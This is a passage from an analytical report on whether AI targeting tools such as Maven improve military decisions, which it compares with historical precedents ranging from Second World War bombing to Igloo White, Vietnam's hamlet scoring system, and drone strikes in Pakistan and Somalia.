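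They see this as anchoring and automation bias. The player's remark sounds like automation bias, since the team already had evidence that the plan was wrong. But the other players caught the error, and there is no count of how often unaided teams overlook their own resource limits. If about half of the human plans in the Air Force trial were unworkable, unaided teams may do so quite often.

In the other game, student strategists wrote American policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they evidently didn't defer to it. The lead instructor then noticed that none of them had addressed Taiwan, which Donovan hadn't raised either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason abductively, meaning they can't come up with an explanation or possibility for which they have no precedent.

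That conclusion goes much further than the evidence. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the human students missed it too. Taiwan is also a long-standing issue between China and the United States, so a model could have raised it from its training data. A better-supported worry is that the students and the chatbot had the same blind spot because they worked from the same scenario. GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and newer models might do better on both games. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the War College is running more games.

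The seemingly opposite results on resource limits from Donovan and the best Air Force tool came from different tasks. The Air Force tool had to produce one kind of plan from carefully prepared tables of weapons, while Donovan, a general chatbot, was answering an open request. An officer who has seen the Air Force tool succeed could easily expect too much of Donovan, especially if both appear in the same program.

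### What exercises leave out

| Trial | What it compared | Which meaning of "better" it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon | 20 people with Maven in exercises, 2,000 people in a war | Probably speed, and staff numbers |
| Maven accuracy tests | Software and analysts, separately | Correct identification |
| Second DASH trial | Software and human teams | Speed, and whether plans would work, which is part of military effect |
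| Third DASH trial | Six tools and human teams | The same |
| War College games | No measured comparison | None, though observers commented on military and strategic effect |

The table does not cover proportionality. None of these trials reported whether officers with AI tools were better at judging harm to civilians, and no real civilians live near practice targets.

Most of the exercises and trials also lacked an enemy trying to fool the software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, when armies can't hide their vehicles. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites a rule from the naval writer Wayne Hughes that people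 consistently overestimate how well weapons will work before they use them in combat, and there's no obvious reason targeting software would be an exception.

Exercises lack stale databases because the organisers write the data shortly before the start, so the list of barracks is correct unless they put a mistake in it. The Air Force's briefing papers were long and unfamiliar, but the accounts of the trial don't suggest that any of the information was false.

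As in the experiments, the stakes were low. Ohlund's team put people under time pressure but not in danger, and a player who approves a bad plan in a wargame risks only losing the game. In war, officers may be too frightened and tired to check a plan at all.

These omissions don't all favour the software. Fear and exhaustion affect people but not the program, so a calm exercise may understate how much a tool would help. Decoys and outdated entries probably do more damage to a staff that relies on software to find its targets, so an exercise without them may overstate the benefit. Because the errors run in both directions, one can't correct for them by marking down every exercise result by a fixed amount.

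The best reply to the critics is that exercises are the only setting in which a full staff can use its real tools while someone knows the right answer in advance. The organisers set up the range, so they know what is at every site, including those the staff chose not to strike. They can also give two similar staffs the same problem and let only one use the tool. The scenario could include decoys, outdated database entries and civilians. A later section describes how to build such a test.

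The reply is right about what exercises could do, but trials so far have made little use of this advantage. The XVIII Airborne Corps has run Scarlet Dragon for years, with known targets and continuous testing of the software. The public result is a ratio of staff sizes. The Corps could have used the same exercises to count wrong approvals and missed targets with and without Maven.

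## Earlier military technologies that promised better strikes

Older technologies are easier to judge than AI tools because the wars they were used in are over. Investigators have inspected the bombed factories and read the enemy's files, so they can compare what commanders believed with what happened. But historians tend to write about spectacular disappointments, and Grossman, in *Book Review*, notes that people have disparaged new military technology since at least the machine gun. The cases below therefore include some successes.

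### Bombing in the Second World War

In 1941 the Royal Air Force (RAF) maintained that a large proportion of its bombs were hitting their targets in Germany, according to War History Online. It relied on what crews reported when they landed. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compare those reports with 633 photographs taken from the bombers. Only one in three of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, the figure was one in ten. These figures exclude crews who admitted they had failed to bomb the target, so the whole force did even worse.

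The Butt Report corrected a false belief but didn't lead to more careful bombing. Better navigation aids came slowly. In April 1942, 69 aircraft set out for Cologne with orders to bomb using only Gee, a new radio aid, and some bombs fell as far as ten miles away, according to Canada's official air force history. Meanwhile, the RAF chose targets it could hit, which meant whole cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, estimated that air attacks killed at least 305,000 people in Germany. It also concluded that the city raids before autumn 1944 had not substantially affected the course of war production.

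The Americans expected more accurate bombing from the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer that used the aircraft's height, speed and drift to calculate when to release the bombs. Crews did so well on practice ranges that people talked of dropping a bomb into a pickle barrel. Over Germany, they had to contend with cloud, smoke, anti-aircraft fire and the tight formations they flew for protection. Only about 20% of the bombs they aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

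*AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of a 1942 American air war plan, allowed for lower accuracy in combat by assuming an average error of 1,000 feet, about 1.5 times the error in practice bombing. If the errors followed a bell curve, roughly half the bombs would land within 1,000 feet of the target. In 1943, 16% did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Precision bombing also exposed crews to German fighters, a danger absent from the practice ranges, because bombardiers needed daylight to aim. In October 1943, 228 bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt beyond the range of their escorts, and 62 did not return. An earlier raid had cut production there to 35% of its previous level. But the Germans drew on stocks, redesigned equipment and repaired the machines, which had suffered much less than the buildings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential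 war production.

The attacks on synthetic oil plants worked much better, though not because of better aim. Bombers attacked Leuna, the largest plant, 22 times, often in bad weather. Their accuracy was low compared with other targets, so a count of bombs near the aiming point would have ranked Leuna among the poorer efforts. But they returned when the Germans got the plant running again, and it averaged 9% of capacity over the following year. By contrast, they had stayed away from Schweinfurt for four months after their losses there. Monthly output from all the synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September 1944.

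Germany also had some control over what the Allies could learn. According to captured minutes, Hitler ordered officials not to contradict a New York Times report that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, because he wanted people to believe the report. German records show that steel production there fell by only about 10% during the RAF's 1943 attack on the industry.

### Truck kills on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

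Igloo White is probably the closest precedent for Maven. From late 1967, American aircraft dropped sensors that picked up sound and ground vibration along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors at 20,000. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, aircraft relayed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand, where staff interpreted them and sent targets to commanders.

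The detection worked. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the Air Force's official history, quotes a general who inspected the centre during the 1970–71 dry season and found that it was locating and tracking vehicles in under five minutes.

The Air Force measured success largely in trucks. For that same season it claimed to have destroyed or damaged around 20,000, more than American intelligence thought North Vietnam had. Gunship crews made many of these claims at night, and reconnaissance photographs showed far fewer wrecks the next day. Airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" had consumed the rest. The CIA reportedly discounted the claims by about three-quarters, which would leave about 5,000. Even a correct count wouldn't have measured how much cargo got through, which was what mattered to the soldiers in South Vietnam. Truck kills were one of several numbers used to measure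 progress in that war, including the hamlet scores in the next section.

Nalty concludes that the bombing only inconvenienced the enemy. The system cost about two billion dollars to set up and at least as much to run. In March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Defenders of the campaign can point out that the invasion came late and did not overrun the country, but nobody knows how much the bombing contributed to either outcome.

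Routine also made the bombing predictable. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Air Force's control centre for these strikes, complained that aircraft hit essentially the same choke points every dry season. The North Vietnamese therefore knew where to put their repair crews and anti-aircraft guns. Planners also timed daytime flights around the ground crews' shift change, which left a gap in coverage late each afternoon. These habits helped truck drivers even though sensors could detect a truck within minutes.

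### Tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* (1999) reports that William Cohen, the American defence secretary, called it the most precise air campaign in history. Estimates of how many tanks the campaign destroyed varied with when they were made and what evidence was accepted as proof.

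| Claim or finding | Tanks |
|---|---|
| American military leaders, late in the war | About 150 (half of 300) |
| General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Around 120 |
| General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, soon afterwards | 110 |
| NATO reassessment, September 1999 | 93 hit |
| Those with physical evidence of destruction | 26, including 12 self-propelled guns |

The first claim and Clark's reduction come from NDU Press (2019), which says NATO officials had watched Serbian forces withdraw with their armour. Shelton's figure comes from Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000) divides the 26 into 14 tanks and 12 guns. The Independent reports that the remaining 67 hits depended on what NATO called multiple sources.

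In May 2000, Newsweek published figures from an unreleased Air Force document that listed only 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed" (Dejevsky, 2000, *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*). *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, replied that the reporters had a working draft. The magazine's *True Blue* (2000) added that the Air Force's investigators had studied only equipment still in Kosovo. On this view, the Serbs had towed the other wrecks away. A letter to the magazine called that a standard Air Force excuse and said that only 40 of the 956 munitions NATO used against the tanks in question were guided.

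The 26 are best treated as a minimum, since an army has good reasons to recover damaged tanks. But if the count of 40 guided munitions applies to all 93 claimed hits, unguided bombs must have hit at least 53 of the vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with the campaign's reputation for precision. The investigators also thought it reasonable to assume that pilots had mistaken some other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, for tanks or armoured personnel carriers.

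The tank count may not have mattered much to the outcome. NDU Press attributes Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic's surrender to the threat that continued bombing posed to the economy, his wish to stay in power, and Russian pressure. If so, the number of tanks destroyed, whether 26 or 150, would not show whether the campaign had worked.

### Raids in Anbar

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, spent six months of 2007 and 2008 as a reserve officer in a special operations headquarters in Anbar, western Iraq. The unit, led by Navy SEALs, carried out more than 200 raids and captured more than 300 people. It imitated a more powerful American command that used each raid to gather intelligence for the next. Computers, drones and intercepted calls were meant to reveal an insurgent network faster than the insurgents could rebuild it.

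*Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes how analysts drew network diagrams in which a vague link such as "associated" could turn a delivery boy into a suspect. Headquarters kept a top-ten list of targets, but divided it evenly among three subordinate units to avoid appearing to favour one. Staff summarised each suspect in a set of slides, which left out the doubts about the evidence. The people who might have raised those doubts had lower status than the commandos and often kept quiet.

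The spreadsheet for tracking missions had no field for the target's name and little about outcomes. The file server held over a million files, and half of the new ones were duplicates. To find out whether raids had caught the right people, somebody would have had to piece together information from several offices by hand. The unit was doing well on the measures it tracked, which were completed missions, weapons finds and detainees, but the top targets on its list when Lindsay arrived were still there when he left.

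Lindsay suspects that the raids did little to weaken al-Qaeda in Iraq and may have turned families against the Americans, but he says he couldn't measure either effect. He also admits to a bias, because his job was to promote alternatives to raiding. His evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that the unit had no practical way to find out whether it was wrong. It did learn quickly about anything that endangered its own men, because their injuries were obvious without a database.

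Lindsay's unit didn't represent all networked raiding. The command it imitated removed as many as 12,000 alleged insurgents between 2003 and 2008, and many credit it with crippling the insurgency. Others credit the Anbar tribes, who turned against al-Qaeda at about the same time. But better-resourced units also made serious mistakes. In a case Lindsay cites from Afghanistan, a special operations unit mistook a local political figure's name for an insurgent's alias, followed the telephone intercepts, and attacked an election convoy.

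### Drones and the number of strikes

Armed drones let crews watch a target for hours before firing a precise weapon. Supporters argued that a crew who could wait for a street to empty would kill fewer bystanders. Critics replied that governments would use force more often if doing so put none of their own people at risk. Both could be right, because total errors can rise even when the error rate falls, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

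Evidence from Pakistan partly supports each side. American strikes there rose from a handful a year before 2008 to more than a hundred in 2010, and the main independent counts agree that civilians made up a smaller share of the dead in later years. But the rules for approving strikes also became stricter, so the fall can't be credited to the aircraft alone. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his later book, Lindsay attributes a gradual improvement in drone operations to the large organisation of operators, lawyers and others that grew up around them.

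Whether drones added strikes depends on what they replaced. The United States was unlikely to send bombers or commandos into Pakistan a hundred times a year, so most drone strikes there were probably additional. In Afghanistan, where manned aircraft were already bombing, a drone strike often replaced another air strike. In 2013 Larry Lewis, whose work on civilian harm appears earlier, reported from classified data that drone strikes in Afghanistan over one year had been about ten times as likely as strikes by manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. The two may have flown different missions, and outsiders can't check the data, but the result is a reason to hesitate before assuming that precision and a good camera keep civilian harm low.

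Lindsay makes the best case for drones, which is that many people can review what their crews do. A remote crew needs digital records for almost everything, whereas much of what happened in Anbar was remembered but not recorded. He also reports that studies have long disagreed about whether killing insurgent leaders reduces violence or feeds resentment and recruitment.

### Fighter control in 1940

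Britain's air defence system is the best-known success. Radar stations on the coast detected approaching aircraft, observers tracked them inland, and staff in a filter room reconciled the conflicting reports. Controllers then directed fighters to the raid by radio. The system was meant to let a small force wait on the ground until it had something to intercept, instead of wearing itself out on patrol.

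The RAF had begun practising such interceptions with real aircraft in 1936, before the radar chain was ready. The system still failed badly three days after Britain declared war, when fighters took off on a false alarm, controllers mistook them for raiders, and Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes, killing a pilot. The RAF then improved its identification procedures and rushed to fit its aircraft with electronic identification sets. By the summer of 1940, controllers knew within minutes whether they had sent a squadron to the right place, because its pilots either met the enemy or found no one.

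Even this successful system produced inflated claims. On 15 September 1940 the British announced that they had shot down 185 German aircraft, but the true figure was about 60. The system's value depended on whether fighters kept meeting the raids and whether the German air force could win control of the sky, not on that count.

Night defence was much less successful. An RAF despatch in The London Gazette (1948) says that airborne radar "solved only half the problem" because its range was at most about three and a half miles. Someone still had to guide the fighter close to the bomber and to roughly the same height, so the radar was of little use until the rest of the system could also work in the dark. When the Germans attacked Coventry in November 1940, the defenders flew 123 fighter sorties, according to The Gazette, but the raid wrecked the city centre and killed 380 people.

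### Depth charges

RAF Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines, set its air-dropped depth charges to explode at 100 feet. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* explains that U-boats dived at 2 feet per second and, on average, had been out of sight for 50 seconds when aircraft attacked. The arithmetic was correct, but attacks at this setting sank only about 1% of submerged boats.

In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett set up a research section in the command, staffed by scientists from a mix of fields, according to Lancaster University. They saw that the average was a poor guide for setting the depth of the charges. A boat that had been under for 50 seconds could have turned in any direction, so the crew would probably miss it at any depth setting. A boat that had only just dived was much easier to aim at, but it was so far above 100 feet that a charge exploding there couldn't sink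 it. HistoryNet puts the lethal radius at about 20 feet.

After the command changed the setting to 25 feet, attacks sank 7% of submerged boats and damaged 11%, compared with 1% and 14% before. If the scientists had counted sunk and damaged boats together, they would have seen a rise from 15% to 18% and might have dismissed the change as minor. Sinkings were the right thing to count because Coastal Command's tactical instructions made destroying U-boats the primary object and everything else secondary. Large effects also take fewer cases to detect. About 160 attacks in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 7%, by the same formula that required 430 strikes in each group to detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

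This was still a before-and-after comparison, and the explosive changed at around the same time. The historian Colin Baxter credits a new depth charge filled with Torpex. Torpex was roughly 50% stronger than TNT, but the research section found that the force of an explosion fell roughly with the square of the distance, according to Lancaster University. A charge 50% stronger would therefore have a lethal radius about 22% larger and could sink a boat within about 1.8 times the volume of water. That might have raised the success rate from 1% to 2%. Most of the improvement would then have come from the depth setting and perhaps better aim.

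The scientists' choice of measure also made the anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships look worthwhile, even though the guns seldom shot anything down. The guns were there to save ships, so sinkings were a better test than aircraft shot down. Analysts found that level bombing attacks sank 25% of the ships that didn't fire and 10% of those that did, according to Naval Gazing. Ships that fired may have differed in other ways, such as having more alert crews.

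### What the better cases had in common

| Case | Independent check during the war | How soon users learned | Did the measure fit the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter control by day | Partly, since many wrecks fell on British soil | Minutes | Yes |
| Depth charges | Yes, by scientists | Months | Yes |
| Raids on oil plants | Yes, by photographs and intercepted messages | Days or weeks | Yes |
| RAF bombing after Butt | Yes, by photographs | Days or weeks | No, it measured distance from the target |
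| Igloo White | Partly, through CIA discounting | Months | No |
| Kosovo | No, until teams arrived after the war | Months | No |
| Anbar | No | Never, for most raids | No |

The three cases that went well were the only ones in which people measured something close to what they wanted to achieve. Fast feedback helped fighter control and the oil raids, but the depth-charge scientists succeeded with results that took months. All three cases also had at least a partial independent check, but so did Igloo White and the RAF after the Butt Report. Photographs alone weren't enough. According to the Government of Canada's history, RAF crews brought back 468 bombing photographs from one Berlin raid, and only five showed points within three miles of the aiming point. The RAF knew about its errors but kept bombing cities because it believed this would help win the war.

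These tools may instead have succeeded because their targets were easy to recognise, which also made it possible to measure results. A German bomber over Kent or a submarine in the Atlantic was hard to confuse with a civilian, and almost no civilians were nearby. The oil campaign partly counters this explanation, since the plants were on land and the attackers had to contend with smoke, repairs and deception. But a refinery is also large and stays in one place. No case in the table shows good measurement making a tool succeed when its main difficulty was telling fighters from civilians.

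### How far the comparison with AI holds

The bombsight and the depth charge affected how accurately crews hit targets that someone had already chosen. AI tools also influence what officers believe the target is. A photograph of a crater can show that a bomb missed by five miles, but it may not show that the men in the building were farmers. Igloo White and the Anbar headquarters are closer parallels because they produced targets as well as helping to attack them. Both did poorly, but two cases are far too few to predict how Maven will do.

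Lindsay's book *Information Technology and Military Power* attributes NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to uncoordinated handling of information, a problem similar to the outdated database entries described earlier. More precise bombs would not have prevented the mistake, and an AI tool that used the same information could have repeated it.

AI tools have a large advantage over most of these older systems because they can record their own use. Lindsay's colleagues would have needed weeks to connect their raids with their targets. A platform that handles a target nomination from detection to firing could store what each person saw, how long they looked and what they decided. That record wouldn't establish who was in the building, but nobody could use the excuse that the decision can't be reconstructed.

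Software also changes much faster than a bombsight. Blackett's scientists could study months of attacks because a depth charge set to 25 feet in March behaved the same way in June. An AI model may be updated several times in that period, so officers may be using a different version by the time investigators have confirmed enough strikes to measure its errors. Frequent updates let developers fix a fault within days, as they did for the XVIII Airborne Corps, but only if somebody has noticed it.

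## A scoring system in Vietnam and the measured effect of the bombing it steered

Besides Igloo White, American planners in the Vietnam War had a computer that graded hamlets. Because it rounded its results, some hamlets got a worse grade than others that were almost identical, and aircraft then bombed the hamlets with worse grades more often. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) used these differences in rounding to estimate the effects of the bombing.

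### How a hamlet got its grade

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) began in 1967. At first, American advisers in each district graded hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades didn't always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, about each hamlet's security, politics and economy.

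A mainframe computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it started with the five grades equally likely and updated their probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If attacks were ten times as common in E hamlets as in A hamlets, a reported attack multiplied the odds of an E relative to an A by ten. The program then averaged the grades, weighted by their probabilities, counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1. It rounded the result to the nearest whole number, so a 4.49 became a 4, or B, and a 4.51 became a 5, or A. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4.

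The probabilities came from surveys of field officers, who were told in at least one survey that they had been selected to help design "a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. Large changes in the grade did reflect changes in security, but the exact cut-offs were arbitrary.

*Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) reports that the scoring system was highly controversial even at the time. David Donovan, a former officer, complained in a memoir that overworked advisers answered its questions hastily and inflated the results as time went on. Dell and Querubin reply that scores tended to fall in the years they studied.

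More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of these in advance from a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before assigning an aircraft, but the military cut this process down as the air war grew. They considered a hamlet's grade along with factors such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. They saw only the rounded grade, according to the two researchers' VoxEU summary, *Nation building through foreign intervention*.

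### Comparing hamlets on either side of a cut-off

A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets could mislead, because planners bombed places where the insurgents were already strong. Regression discontinuity avoids this by comparing only cases just either side of a cut-off. A hamlet scoring 4.49 was hardly different from one scoring 4.51, but planners saw a B for the first and an A for the second.

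In an invented example, 1,000 hamlets score just below a cut-off and 1,000 just above it. Aircraft bomb the first group in 30% of months and the second in 25%. A year later, guerrillas are active in 40% of the first group and 38% of the second. If the grade affected guerrilla activity only through the bombing, then 5 extra percentage points of bombing caused 2 extra points of guerrilla activity. At that rate, bombing a hamlet in 25% of months instead of never would raise the chance of guerrilla activity by 10 points. Researchers also fit a line to the data on each side of the cut-off so they don't mistake a gradual trend for a jump.

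The real cut-offs were harder to locate because the grade combined 19 scores. Dell and Querubin recalculated the unrounded scores and measured how far each hamlet's scores were from the nearest point at which its overall grade would change. They used each hamlet once, the first time it came close to a cut-off, which gave them about 12,200 hamlets.

In the quarter after the grading, the share of months with air or artillery fire near a populated area was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cut-off than for those just above. The average share was 28%. The gap was still 4.4 points over the rest of the American war, because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and brought more bombing. Planners could have taken each new low grade as confirmation that the hamlet was a sound target.

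The size of the jump varied between grades.

| Cut-off | Share of hamlets | Chance of being hit in a month, just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 35% | About 5% | About 10% |
| B/C | 46% | About 25% | About 30% |
| C/D | 16% | About 50% | About 50% |
| D/E | 3% | About 55% | Nearly 75% |

### Could something else explain the difference?

The method fails if the hamlets on the two sides already differed. Dell and Querubin compared them on 43 measures from the quarter before the grading, and only two showed a statistically significant difference, about what one would expect by chance. Viet Cong attacks on troops had also been similar on both sides since 1964. (The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents in South Vietnam.)

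The comparison would also fail if advisers had manipulated the scoring to move favoured hamlets across the threshold. They could hardly have done so, because the probabilities were classified and the calculation needed one of the most powerful computers in the world. Hamlets also did not cluster on either side of the threshold.

The most convincing check comes from 1969, when the computer produced grades in a pilot but nobody sent them to planners. That year's cut-offs had no effect on later bombing. The C/D cut-off provides a similar test because bombing didn't jump there, and later insecurity didn't jump there either.

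If the grade also affected where other resources went, their effects would be mistaken for those of the bombing. The researchers found no immediate jump in ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams.

Most of the results come from the same questionnaires as the grades, and advisers might have reported more insurgents to justify the bombing, or fewer to show that it was working. But public opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers also found that people just below the cut-offs saw more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police. South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the questionnaires for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect did not detectably change.

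### More insurgents and weaker local government

The estimates below are for a hamlet that went from no bombing to the average amount, which was fire near a populated area in 26% of months. The ranges are 95% margins calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 | +4 to +26 |
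| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack in a month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Village committee fully staffed | 84% | −21 | −40 to −1 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

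The direction of the effects is much more certain than their size. Judging by the published coefficients, being just below a cut-off raised the chance of an active guerrilla squad by only about 4.5 points. The 27-point figure comes from scaling that up about sixfold, assuming that the first month of bombing does as much harm as the tenth. But nearly all the estimates point in the same direction. When the researchers combined the security questions into one measure to avoid singling out lucky results, the chance that a hamlet was in the more secure group fell by 17 points.

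The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, and nearby villages showed little change in either direction, so more squads meant more recruits rather than Viet Cong moving from one village to another. The bombing also did not drive as many people into government-held cities as some American strategists had hoped.

Dell and Querubin think grievance is the most likely cause. The F-105, a common bomber, dropped only half its bombs within 447 feet of the aiming point, and part-time guerrillas lived among their neighbours. Economic damage appeared later and was weaker, though the economic data are too noisy to rule it out as a cause.

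### No comparison with planners who had no score

The study estimates the effect of extra bombing on hamlets near a cut-off, where the grade changed the decision. Planners with good intelligence about a Viet Cong base would have bombed it whatever its grade, so those strikes don't influence the estimates. Of the five meanings of "better" given earlier, the study measures military and strategic effect. It can't show how often the bombs hit a lawful target.

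The study also doesn't compare decisions made with the score against decisions made without it. Every hamlet had a grade, so it compares planners who saw a B with planners who saw an A. Without HES, planners might have spared more villages because they would have had less reason to suspect them. Or they might have bombed more widely, or gone back to the advisers' impressions and picked different villages.

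The study implies that when a lower grade led planners to bomb a hamlet they would otherwise have left alone, the bombing on average damaged their own cause. But higher grades also led them to spare hamlets, and the study doesn't show which effect was larger. The Americans could have had a reasonably accurate measure of insecurity and used it badly, by treating insecurity as a reason to bomb.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

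Other researchers have found that strikes reduce violence. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) associate the American drone programme in Pakistan with about 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month. The damage from the strikes can't fully explain the fall. Insurgents also feared being targeted, so they moved and communicated less and stopped trusting one another.

Mir and Moore estimate the effect of a whole programme of surveillance and strikes, while Dell and Querubin estimate the effect of more bombing in places where planners knew little. Insurgents in Pakistan could lower their risk by staying off the phone, which also made them less dangerous, but Vietnamese farmers had no similar option because they couldn't expel the armed men who drew the bombs.

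The outcomes differ too. A campaign can suppress attacks for a while and still create recruits. *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, which covers 2007 to 2011, gives some support to the view that strikes helped, but it found no sign of long-term effects and lacked the data to test whether strikes increased recruitment. The Vietnam study has better evidence of cause because rounding in the scoring system influenced where bombs fell, and drone targeting had no similar source of chance variation. Mir and Moore therefore have to assume how violence would have changed without the drone programme.

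Two other studies suggest that accuracy alone does not determine whether strikes work or backfire. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled, even though the gunners were often drunk and fired at random intervals. In Pakistan, Rigterink examined 137 drone strikes aimed at individual leaders and argued that whether they hit or missed was essentially random, according to Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. A tool that identified every target correctly could therefore still make a campaign less effective.

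### Cut-offs in modern tools

A modern AI tool would allow the same design if it turned a fine-grained score into a yes or no that changed what officers did. For example, a tool might mark an object on the map only when its confidence is at least 0.80. Analysts would then see a mark at a site that scored 0.81 but not at one that scored 0.79. If staff attacked the first kind of site more often, the mark was the reason. Someone who also found out what was at both kinds of site could count wrong strikes and missed targets with and without the mark.

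This would come closer than the Vietnam study to showing whether advice improves decisions, because some sites would get no mark. But it would cover only borderline detections, where the tool's confidence is lowest. Staff used to the software may also treat an unmarked site as checked and clear, while staff who had never had the tool would not.

The non-combatant casualty cut-off described earlier could have supported a similar test. With a cut-off of 20, a strike expected to kill 21 civilians went to a superior. Comparing those strikes with ones expected to kill 20 would show what the review added, provided nobody adjusted the estimates. Staff could see the estimates and had a reason to keep them low. Many 20s and hardly any 21s in the log would suggest that staff had adjusted the estimates, which would make the comparison unreliable.

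Researchers can also use a geographic boundary instead of a cut-off. Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets near the boundary between a region under the Marines and one under the Army, which relied more on heavy firepower. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets less on the Marines' side, but Dell and Querubin could not rule out that other differences between the Army and the Marines affected this result. If one headquarters used an AI tool and its neighbour didn't, researchers could compare strikes on either side of their boundary, provided the two headquarters were otherwise alike.

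The cut-off design needs many cases. Even with about 12,200 hamlets, the ranges in the table above are wide. A campaign as large as the one in Iran might still not provide enough cases, because only some of its targets would have been close to any one cut-off.

It also needs records that a military might not think to keep, including the exact score before rounding, the model version and cut-off in force that day, what each officer saw, and what they decided. The records must cover sites that scored below the cut-off, even though software may discard their data. Somebody must also collect the results in the same way whether or not anyone attacked the site. HES data met this requirement unusually well because advisers kept answering the questions about hamlets that nobody had bombed.

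The study was possible only by luck. The computer never saved the unrounded scores, and the answers survived on data tapes that would probably have been destroyed if they had not been subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, ran the calculation again and reproduced every rounded score on the tapes. Nobody could recompute a modern neural network's scores from a few printed tables. If the developers overwrite an old version of the model, any scores they didn't save from it cannot be recovered.

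## Civilian harm and strike numbers before and after AI tools were introduced

The Vietnam study had a score and an outcome for each of thousands of hamlets. For campaigns that used AI tools, outsiders have little more than totals, such as how many targets an air force struck and how many civilians reportedly died. They can still compare the totals from before and after a tool was introduced, as someone has done for Somalia.

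### Somalia on either side of Maven's arrival

According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures are as relayed by Bot Mutiny, and the third row is deaths divided by strikes.

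| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by 40% or more |

If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 came from the increase in deaths per strike.

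The rise in harm per strike could easily be due to chance. About 9 of the earlier strikes (1 in 7) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the later ones (1 in 5). If the risk had not changed, a gap that large would still appear about one time in four. By the formula used earlier for wrong strikes, a study would need around 680 strikes in each period to reliably detect a rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5. Deaths per strike are even less certain, because a single strike can change the average substantially.

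The direction of the change also depends on how far back the comparison goes. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars totals for whole presidencies. Under Bush and Obama, 67 strikes and ground operations led to between 59 and 157 alleged civilian deaths, or at least 0.9 per action. Under Trump, 276 actions led to between 134 and 174 alleged deaths, or at most 0.6 per action, so harm per action fell on this baseline. The two-year window is the better choice because the older actions include different weapons and different kinds of raid, but its result is weak because it reverses when the comparison starts earlier.

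### The strikes had already increased

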